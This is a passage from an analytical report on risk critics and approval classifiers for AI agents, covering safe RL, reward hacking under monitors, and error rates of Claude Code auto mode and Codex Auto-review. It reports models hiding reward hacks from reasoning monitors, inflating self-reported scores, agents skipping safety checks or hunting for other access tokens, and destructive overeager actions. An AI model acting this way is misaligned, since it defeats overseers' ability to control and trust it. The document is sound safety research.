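The critic's risk estimates look very accurate on average, but most of its mistakes at the 0.25 threshold were permissive, putting the risk below the threshold when it should have been above. Liu and colleagues compared each estimate with the risk that the same formula gave for the patient's actual glucose response. The average error was 0.0001, and the two figures fell on the same side of the threshold in 98.12% of steps. The estimated risk was above the threshold in 47.60% of steps, and the recalculated risk in 49.27%. These figures imply that the critic wrongly put the risk below the threshold in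 about 1.8% of steps and wrongly above it in about 0.1%, so about 94% of its mistakes at the threshold were permissive.

Selecting actions by their estimated risk would produce this pattern, but so would a critic that reacts slowly to sudden changes. The mistakes were also fairly rare, at about 3.4% of the steps that the critic rated below the threshold. More fundamentally, both figures come from the same risk formula, so comparing them can't reveal an error in it. If the estimates are for the doses that the controller gave, then in nearly half of the steps no dose was rated below the threshold, and the controller simply gave the one rated least risky.

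### Why learning favors underestimated risks

Liu and colleagues prove that their gate limits the true risk, but they assume that the critic is accurate for every state and action. If every estimate is within 2 percentage points of the truth, an action that passes a 25% threshold has a true risk of at most 27%. Selection does little harm in that case because there are no large errors to select.

Real critics are much less accurate for some actions than for others. The paper shows how error shrinks with data using a standard formula, √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of independent examples and δ is the accepted chance that the error is larger. With δ at 5%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for an action the agent has tried 1,000 times and 43 points for one it has tried ten times. An agent that mostly repeats a few actions produces thousands of examples of those and hardly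 any of the rest. A neural network estimates the risk of the rarely tried actions by generalizing from similar ones, and its estimates may be badly wrong.

Suppose an agent has one familiar action, which the critic correctly rates at a 4% risk, and twenty unfamiliar actions that would earn more reward but have a true risk of 20%. The critic's estimates for the unfamiliar actions are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the agent may take only actions with an estimated risk below 5%, each unfamiliar action has a 7% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 75%. If one does, the agent will choose it over the familiar action because it earns more. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, with the errors concentrated in the actions that the agent has tried least.

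Further training corrects some of these mistakes. If the agent keeps taking an action with a 20% risk, it will fail about once in five tries, and the critic's estimate will rise. The agent may then switch to another action whose risk the critic underestimates. If that action fails only once in a thousand tries, the estimate can stay too low for a long time. Overestimates are even harder to correct, because the agent never takes the actions that the gate blocks. Gated training can therefore leave an agent avoiding some safe actions while still taking risky ones that rarely fail but do great damage when they do.

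The recursive equation spreads an error in one action's estimate to the estimates for earlier actions. In the robot example, suppose the critic rates the second step at 2% instead of 20%. The estimate for the first step then becomes 10% + 90% × 2%, or 11.8% instead of 28%. If ten safe steps lead up to this point, the estimate for the earliest one still contains about 90% of that error, because the discount removes only 1% per step. The policy also chooses the next action used in each update, so when it favors actions with low estimated risk, the updates use underestimates more often than overestimates.

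The insulin controller avoids this spread in its risk estimates because it predicts only near-term failures. Its reward estimates are still recursive, and they assume that the agent will take the best next action the gate allows. If the gate wrongly allows a dangerous but rewarding action, the estimated reward rises for every action that leads to it.

### Raising the estimates for unfamiliar actions

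One remedy is to make the critic overestimate risk where it has little data. Bharadhwaj and colleagues did this in 2020 by adapting a method called conservative Q-learning, which two of them had developed with other colleagues to stop agents from overestimating the reward of unfamiliar actions. They train the safety critic to minimize a loss, a number that measures how bad its estimates are:

loss = ½ × average of (Q − target)² − α × (average Q for the policy's actions − average Q for the actions in the data)

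The target is the right-hand side of the recursive equation. The first part of the loss pulls each estimate toward its target. The second part raises estimates for actions the current policy would take and lowers them for actions in the stored data, and α sets the strength of this effect. If the policy takes each action as often as it appears in the data, the increases and decreases cancel out.

If the critic could set each action's estimate separately, the lowest loss would come from this rule:

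estimate = target + α × (share of the policy's actions ÷ share of the data − 1)

Take three actions with a target of 10% each, and set α to 0.05, the smallest of the three values that Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried:

| Action | Share of the data | Share of the policy's actions | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 9% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 15% |

The policy now takes action C twice as often as it appears in the data, so the risk estimate for C rises by half. The policy takes action A less often than before, and the estimate for A is below its target. The average estimate over the policy's actions is 10.6%, so the critic overestimates risk on average but not for every action. The average overestimate is also specific to the policy the critic trained with, and the critic would underestimate the risk of an agent that preferred action A.

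During training, the agent draws up to 100 possible actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Ideally that estimate is also below a threshold, which becomes stricter as failures increase. With an allowed failure rate of 3%, the threshold is 0.03% when there are no recent failures and falls to zero if the recent failure rate reaches 3%. Taking the lowest of 100 estimates strongly favors underestimates. If the actions were equally risky and the errors independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate would be about 2.5 standard deviations too low, so the added caution has to offset a large error.

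### What the guarantee requires

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that the agent fails after each policy update. It holds with high probability and, in slightly simplified notation, reads:

failure probability ≤ allowed rate + sampling error − D / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × m / (1 − γ)²

D is the critic's average overestimate, and δ now limits how much the policy can change in one update. The last term allows for the new policy being more dangerous than the old one. In that term, m is the most that one action from the new policy could change the failure probability in any state.

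In the experiments, γ was 0.99 and δ was 0.01, which makes the last two terms −100 × D + 1,400 × m. Leaving aside sampling error, the limit exceeds the allowed rate unless D is at least 14 times m. If m is one percentage point, the critic must overestimate by an average of 14 points. Nobody knows m before the update, so the paper uses the largest possible value, which it gives as 2. D would then have to be at least 28, which is impossible because D measures an error in the difference between two probabilities. The theorem correctly shows that overestimating risk and changing the policy slowly both help, but with these settings it can't guarantee a low failure rate in advance.

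The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toplling it, and making a four-legged robot walk without falling. The conservative critic reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration, and the agents earned similar or higher rewards. An alternative that used twenty critics to measure uncertainty also eventually reached a failure rate near zero, but took longer.

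Failures still occurred when the allowed rate was zero, mostly early in training, when the critic had been trained on too few failures to recognize danger. The average failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 attempts at a task, each up to 500 steps long. Giving the critic 1,000 labeled examples before training reduced failures in the car task, which suggests people could prevent some early failures if they can supply examples of danger.

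Agents with stricter risk limits took longer to earn high rewards. If the critic overestimates risk too much, every action's estimated risk is above the threshold, and an agent allowed to take only actions below it would stop altogether. Taking the action with the lowest estimated risk out of 100 avoids this, but the formal guarantee no longer applies when that estimate is above the threshold.

Liu and colleagues' 2026 controller uses a more pessimistic estimate of the reward when the estimated risk is high, rather than raising its risk estimates for unfamiliar actions. This offers little protection against an underestimated risk, since a dangerous action with a low risk estimate gets nearly the highest of the five reward estimates. The newer method has other advantages, such as being designed for situations where the agent can't see everything that matters. A designer could combine the two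 methods by raising the risk estimates for unfamiliar doses before comparing them with the threshold.

### Training a model against a monitor

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train large language models, for example by rewarding a model when its code passes a set of tests. The model may find a shortcut, known as a reward hack, that earns the reward without doing the task properly. A developer can add a monitor that removes the reward when it detects a shortcut. This monitor resembles the models that approve or block agents' actions in finished products, but its judgments also affect what the agent learns.

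*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) calculates when this penalty leads to concealment. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, minus 0.1 for effort and another 0.1 if the agent hides the shortcut. The monitor catches 90% of open shortcuts and 20% of hidden ones.

| | Open shortcut | Hidden shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Reward lost if caught | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6 |

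Adding the penalty makes the hidden shortcut earn more reward than the open one, because hiding lowers the reward by 0.1 but avoids an expected penalty of 0.7. Honest work still earns the most if the task is solvable and the effort lowers the reward by less than 0.4. If the task is impossible, honest work earns nothing, and training favors the hidden shortcut.

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) applies a similar analysis to AI agents that have safety instructions and an imperfect monitor, and argues that more training can make an agent less safe because the agent gets better at evading the monitor. In the example above, hidden shortcuts would earn nothing on average if a better monitor caught 80% of them, but further training could lower that detection rate again.

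*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports an accidental experiment of this kind at Google. In a small training run, a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was not part of any model that Google released. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can make use of this text. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, a language model that read a coding agent's reasoning caught reward hacks much more reliably than one that saw only the agent's actions and outputs.

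Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Hacking-related words fell much more than open hacking did. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the signs in the solutions, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, or by about 10%, while unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who judged the run by the model's reasoning alone would have wrongly concluded that hacking was declining.

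Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. The model still mentioned hacks about as often as before, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the concealment. The comparison is useful because reasoning can become misleading for other reasons. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to hack while their written reasoning was about solving the task properly. This happened when the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the model's original behavior, not one for visible hacking.

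A model can also learn to distort the measurement of its work. In one experiment in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), the reward depended on the agent's own reports about a repair task. After training, the reported score was close to the maximum, but the agent made less progress on the repairs than it had before.

According to *Fixed or just hidden?*, removing the reward for a shortcut works better than penalizing the shortcuts that a monitor detects. If a shortcut earns nothing, hiding it doesn't help, and the model does better by working honestly or giving up. But developers can remove the reward only for shortcuts they have found. Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning, which preserves the reasoning as evidence but leaves the reward for undetected shortcuts in place.

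## Models that approve the actions of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by editing files and running commands on a computer. A wrong command can delete a colleague's work or publish a password, so these agents have usually asked users for permission before each risky step. Users tend to stop reading the requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Some users turned the requests off. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer an approval classifier instead, which is a risk critic built from a language model that allows or blocks the agent's actions.

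### Auto mode in Claude Code

In auto mode, Claude Code handles each proposed action as follows:

1. Fixed rules apply before the classifier does, as Anthropic's configuration guide explains. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do commands that the user has permitted in advance, unless the permission is broad enough to run almost any code, such as a rule allowing every Python command.
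2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control, which records changes to the code.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and file changes outside the project.
4. The classifier's first stage gives a one-word answer, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it doesn't block the action, the action runs.
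5. If the first stage blocks the action, a second stage receives the same input with an instruction to reason carefully, and its answer is final.
6. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example if the agent claimed that the user had already approved a deletion. It also removes the results of earlier actions, such as the contents of files and web pages, because they may contain text that someone has planted to hijack the agent (a prompt injection).

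Removing the agent's explanations and results also removes evidence the classifier could use. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic tested two alternatives. The classifier did worse on actions that went beyond what users wanted when the explanations and results were included. When it saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked some that users had plainly asked for.

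Anthropic has since given the classifier some information about the agent's surroundings, so it can check whether code is about to go to a public destination and whether a command would discard unsaved work (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

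### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit files in its workspace and run local commands but can't use the network or change other files. It needs no approval to act inside the sandbox, but it must request approval to act outside it. The user would normally decide on these requests, but in Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a separate Codex agent does.

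This reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it typically gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant actions and their results, and the exact request. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does. After a denial, the agent must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews.

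The extra context should help the reviewer understand a request, but it also exposes the reviewer to the agent's persuasion and to planted text. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, but they don't say whether the extra context was the cause. They argue that the reviewer should be separate because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat an approval request as one more obstacle.

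Unlike auto mode, Auto-review is not the mode most users start in. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions guide, recommends beginning most tasks with manual approval, and desktop app users have to turn on Auto-review in the settings.

### Anthropic's error rates

A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. In March 2026 Anthropic reported both rates, using three sets of actions. The first came from its employees' everyday work, the second contained real overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized, and the third contained artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

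| | False positives, everyday work (10,000 actions) | False negatives, overeager actions (52) | False negatives, artificial data leaks (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only actions that the first stage blocked, so it can reduce false positives but cannot catch a dangerous action that the first stage missed. It released about 95% of the blocked harmless actions and about 11% of the blocked overeager ones. Without it, the classifier would have blocked about 850 of 10,000 harmless actions instead of about 40.

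The classifier missed nine of the 52 overeager actions, which gives the 17%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

The true rate may also be higher than 17% for reasons that the interval doesn't cover. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to compare versions of the classifier's input, so the chosen design probably did well on them partly by luck, as with the optimizer's curse.

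How much a user should trust an approval or a block depends on both these rates and how often the agent tries something dangerous. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would block about eight of them along with 40 harmless ones. Five out of six blocks would be mistakes, and about two dangerous actions would still go ahead.

### Vague instructions treated as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had approved the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to shared code). The agent then tries a force-push, which can overwrite the shared record of earlier changes. The classifier recognizes the force-push as destructive but treats the request to clean up as permission. In other cases, the classifier took the user's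 approval of a similar earlier action as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

The classifier has to give weight to the user's words, or it would block risky actions that the user wants. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defenses for AI agents, found that auto mode allowed every action tested when the instruction to perform it was in the user's own message. This is usually the right result if the instruction names the exact action, but if the instruction is vague, the classifier has to estimate how far the permission extends.

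People may disagree about which actions are safe, which makes it harder to say when the approving model has missed an unsafe one. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and judge the same 125 agent actions. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. The reviewers were simulated and the set deliberately contained many hard cases, so real developers might agree more on everyday actions.

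### OpenAI's error rates

OpenAI measured how often Auto-review would interrupt useful work by running it on requests that its staff had approved in March 2026. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. If the staff were right every time, Auto-review's false-positive rate was 0.9%. But people who approve nearly everything will also approve some dangerous requests, so a few of its denials may have been correct.

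Trębacz and colleagues also give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

Dangerous actions are too rare in ordinary work for a good test. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, OpenAI would have to check about 52,000 requests to collect as many dangerous cases as Anthropic had. It therefore used synthetic cases of unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Auto-review denied 90.3% of these overeager actions, a false-negative rate of 9.7%.

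That doesn't show that Auto-review is safer than auto mode, whose figure was 17%. The two companies used different cases, and 9.7% falls within the uncertainty around Anthropic's figure. Synthetic cases also include only dangers their makers thought of, and may be more obvious than real cases.

Results also depend on which dangers a test includes. Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases involving malicious code, stolen secrets or uploads to outsiders. When OpenAI added cases of destructive deletion and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the misses were not serious enough to block, and that their researchers often agreed with Auto-review. They also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that hides its intentions, because the model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox.

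### People and the classifier on the same commands

Whether a false-negative rate of 17% is acceptable depends partly on how many dangerous actions a person would have caught. For a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with a coding agent. At one point in each session, the study replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

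Anthropic's figures imply the following overlap:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having a tester check the commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught only from 937 to 943. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same ones. Testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

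The difference is too large to be chance, but the setting limits what it can show about developers at work. The testers worked in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose, and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier has most trouble with plausible steps that the user may or may not have authorized. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier rejected, so the study compares only how often they approved dangerous ones.

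People also judge requests better when they can see what an action will do. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each judge 12 requests from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. A second group, who saw the user's original restrictions, the relevant history and a statement of the consequences, approved 24%. This group also approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests, 86% compared with 92%, and took about twice as long to decide.

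Most of the improvement probably came from the extra information, since a plain log with the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%. These volunteers were likely more alert than developers at work, because half of their requests were unsafe and each volunteer judged only a dozen. Even so, the 13.6% in Anthropic's study seems to reflect people clicking through many short prompts rather than the best that human review can do. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers rely on.

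### An independent test with ambiguous tasks

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on the kind of instruction it handles worst. The researchers wrote 128 requests for four routine jobs: canceling computing jobs, deleting stored files, restarting services and removing old branches (separate lines of work on the same code). In each request the user's goal was clear, but the exact targets, the number of targets or the level of risk was not. Another language model compared each of the agent's actions with a list of what the agent was allowed to change. The model's judgments closely matched a human check of 50 actions.

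The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode's false-negative rate was 81.0%. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Unauthorized actions | Authorized actions |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the classifier | 51 | 42 |
| Classifier allowed | 64 | 47 |
| Classifier blocked | 27 | 22 |

The 93 actions that skipped the classifier were edits to project files. In this test, project files recorded information such as which stored items existed. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an item, it often edited the record instead, which had the same effect. Auto mode treats such edits as routine and doesn't send them to the classifier, so it could not stop any of them.

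The classifier did little better on the actions it received. It blocked 30% of the unauthorized ones and 32% of the authorized ones, so a block was almost no evidence of whether the user had given permission. The 32% figure may be somewhat inflated, because the agent sometimes retried blocked commands one at a time and each retry counted separately. The classifier appeared to react to the scale of an action. It rarely stopped the agent from deleting one branch that belonged to someone else, but it was more likely to stop a command that deleted several at once.

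Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to the tasks used. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, while every task in their test was deliberately ambiguous. The 81% therefore does not estimate how often auto mode misses dangerous actions in everyday use. The test also covered only one type of danger and one agent model, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. Still, the test independently confirms that the classifier had trouble judging how far a user's permission extended.

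### Harm that the command doesn't show

A classifier can also fail when a harmless-looking command runs harmful code. In one task from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the user asks the agent to update a database by running "make migrate". The script behind the command also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested.

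Wu and colleagues built an alternative called Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox without network access before deciding whether to allow it. Caper records which files changed and what the command tried to read or send, and gives a language model a short report. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. The researchers tested it on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of risky programming requests, and on 102 tasks of their own in which a tool secretly destroys a file.

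| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Caper in the researchers' own setup | 6.7% | 7.8% |

Wu and colleagues used models from other companies for both the agent and the classifier, so these figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The fairest comparison is between the middle two rows, where the agent and the approving model were the same.

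Each hidden-harm task also had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Caper's approver blocked 62% of the twins without the report, but only 1% with it. Asking a model to predict a command's effects reduced harm even more than observing them did, but the approver still blocked 62% of the twins.

A malicious program could evade Caper by detecting the sandbox and behaving well until later, and the tests included no such program. Wu and colleagues left out Codex because its reviewer would not have received most of these commands, which do their damage inside the workspace.

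### Comparing guards on the same benchmark

In November 2026, Pan, Tian and colleagues compared several research systems in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, using AgentDojo, a benchmark that tries to hijack agents with prompt injections. Their own system, TAS, generates 200 possible outcomes for each proposed step, scores their risk and judges the step by the worst 5%. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the agent completed its task, for an older and a newer OpenAI model.

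| Guard | GPT-4o: attacks that succeeded | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-5.2: attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.2: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 56.7% | 6.8% | 76.9% |
| Progent (limits on tool use) | 46.5% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 76.9% |
| DRIFT (changing rules, isolation of injections) | 15.8% | 30.6% | 5.1% | 41.5% |
| Firewall (filters on tool inputs and outputs) | 12.7% | 52.8% | 4.9% | 64.3% |
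| AgentSentinel (audits of sensitive operations) | 5.0% | 10.2% | 4.4% | 14.6% |
| GuardAgent (a second agent as checker) | 5.0% | 34.9% | 1.4% | 50.0% |
| TAS | 3.9% | 63.3% | 1.4% | 76.4% |

A guard that prevents attacks is of little use if it also stops the agent from working. AgentSentinel prevented most attacks on GPT-4o, but the agent then completed only a tenth of its tasks. Pan and colleagues also publish false-positive rates for GPT-4o, including 43% with no guard to block anything. That figure is the share of tasks that the agent failed to complete, for whatever reason.

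The choice of agent made as much difference as most of the guards. Fewer attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 without a guard than against GPT-4o with Progent, DRIFT or Firewall. TAS did best overall, but its developers ran the comparison. In a separate measurement, it needed 2.3 times as much computation as an unguarded agent.

That comparison did not include auto mode or Auto-review, but Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested both against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. According to Anthropic, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review. Most of that difference came from the agents themselves, since without any approval system, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore prevented about two thirds of the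 attacks that would have succeeded, while auto mode had almost none to prevent. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the 5.83% figure may already be out of date.

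## Whether the causes of underestimation in banks apply to AI agents

The argument from banks to AI agents has four premises:

1. A risk estimate decides what the agent may do.
2. Whoever produces the estimate gains from a low one.
3. Errors in the estimate are hard to see before they cause harm.
4. The agent can steer toward actions whose risk the estimate understates.

If all four premises hold, the actions that go ahead will be riskier than estimated. The first premise alone produces some of this gap, because selecting actions by an imprecise risk estimate tends to let through those whose risk is underestimated, even if nobody gains from the errors. If somebody does gain, the errors become one-sided. Steering widens the gap, and slow feedback lets it persist. A critic can avoid the gap by overestimating risk from the start, but then it blocks more harmless actions.

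The closest thing an approval classifier has to a risk estimate is the false-negative rate its developer measured in tests. For these classifiers, then, the conclusion is that they let through a larger share of dangerous actions in use than in tests.

### How much the estimate decides

Under IRB, the bank's estimate affects the capital for every loan in an approved portfolio. But fixed rules or a sandbox settle most of a coding agent's actions, so a critic never reviews them. For the rest, the critic's answer usually determines whether the agent may act. OpenAI lets a Codex user approve an action that Auto-review has denied, but the agent may then retry only that exact action, once, and Auto-review can still deny it. Anthropic has instructed its classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. The classifier still has to recognize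 such an action, so the outcome depends on its judgment there too.

The first premise fails where a model only gives advice. Some AI code reviewers, for example, comment on a proposed change and let a developer decide.

### Who gains from a low estimate

A bank estimates the risk, makes the loan and keeps the profit. With a coding agent, these roles belong to different parties.

The agent has the clearest interest in approval, since its training rewards finished tasks. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent's deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with an option to skip the check. Another agent got a login error and began searching the computer for other access tokens. Both agents tried to get around a barrier, though neither case involved fooling a critic. However, the agent doesn't normally produce the risk estimate.

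The reviewing model produces the risk estimate. It gains nothing by approving, since it has no task to finish and no capital to save. But the developer decides how readily it approves, and the developer does have something to gain. The reviewer is in a similar position to a bank's analyst, whose managers choose which risk model to use.

OpenAI has described such a choice openly for a code reviewer that leaves comments. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that they accepted somewhat lower recall, the share of real problems that the reviewer finds, in return for fewer false alarms. The reviewer should comment only if the expected benefit is positive:

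benefit = chance the comment is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would waste 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm also causes a loss of trust equivalent to another 20. The reviewer should then keep quiet about any suspected bug with less than a 37.5% chance of being real. If the bug would waste 6,000 minutes, the reviewer should speak up at a 0.5% chance. The formula itself is therefore unbiased, but it becomes biased if the developer counts the interruptions in full and only part of the harm. This could well happen, because users complain about interruptions every day, while harm is rare and often falls on somebody else.

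Anthropic made a similar tradeoff when it added a second stage that blocks fewer harmless actions but misses more dangerous ones. It has a clear commercial interest in doing so. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests, though this may be because the most active developers adopted it first.

Fewer interruptions can also make users safer, because users are less likely to turn off the checks. Before auto mode became the default, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. Suppose agents attempt 100 dangerous actions. A strict classifier blocks 95% of those it checks, but users have turned it off for 30 of them, so it blocks about 67 in total. A more lenient classifier has three times the false-negative rate, blocking 85% of those it checks, but users have turned it off for only five, so it blocks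 about 81.

The developer's interest in underestimating risk is therefore weaker and more mixed than a bank's. A lower estimated probability of default always saves a bank some capital, while a developer that lets too many risky actions through may lose customers. But a bank also needs a supervisor's approval for its model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared finance and four other industries with AI and found that nobody has yet settled who should model the risks of advanced AI and who should audit the models.

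### Low estimates that benefit nobody

A risk estimate can also be too low when nobody benefits from the error. Language models regularly overestimate their own chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, and separate copies of the same models estimated the chance that each attempt would succeed.

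| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Estimate before the attempt | Estimate after seeing the result | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates also barely separated good work from bad. After seeing the result, the models gave a successful attempt a higher estimate than a failed one only 51 to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers can correct the average with data on past results, and for GPT-5.2-Codex this removed almost all of the average error. The correction can't improve the ranking, so a system that accepted only the highest-rated work would still accept many failures.

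Newer models have the same problem to different degrees. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success at tasks done by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. On the harder of two sets of tasks, every model lowered its prediction, but by less than its success rate fell.

A failed task is not necessarily dangerous, and most failed patches (changes to code) harm nobody. Studies of how models rate their own actions are more relevant to whether AI agents underestimate risk. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same action in two settings. In one, they presented the action in a new conversation. In the other, they asked for the rating in the conversation where the model had taken the action, or seemed to have taken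 it.

Models rated actions as safer and more correct when they judged them in the conversation where they had produced them than in a new one. In one experiment, researchers planted comments in a program that led the model to write insecure code. The model was up to five times as likely to approve that code when asked in the same conversation as when asked in a new one. In a test with ordinary patches, a model rated a working patch above a faulty one in 99% of comparisons in a new conversation, but in 89% when it rated its own patch in the same response that produced it. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for faulty patches. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and at 0 in the original one.

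Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten in most cases, so a model's belief that it wrote the patch doesn't explain the bias. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias either. Starting a new conversation is a simple remedy that largely removes it, and both auto mode and Auto-review use a separate call to a model. But a developer who tested the monitor on a fixed set of examples could easily miss the problem. When the researchers used patches from another model, ratings were 99% accurate even in the format that caused the bias, so such a test would have overstated the monitor's accuracy.

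The copies in Kaddour and colleagues' study were overconfident even in a new conversation, so starting one doesn't eliminate overconfidence. It is also unclear whether models generally favor their own work. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. GPT's patches succeeded more often in the full study, so both models' ratings may simply reflect that GPT's patches were better.

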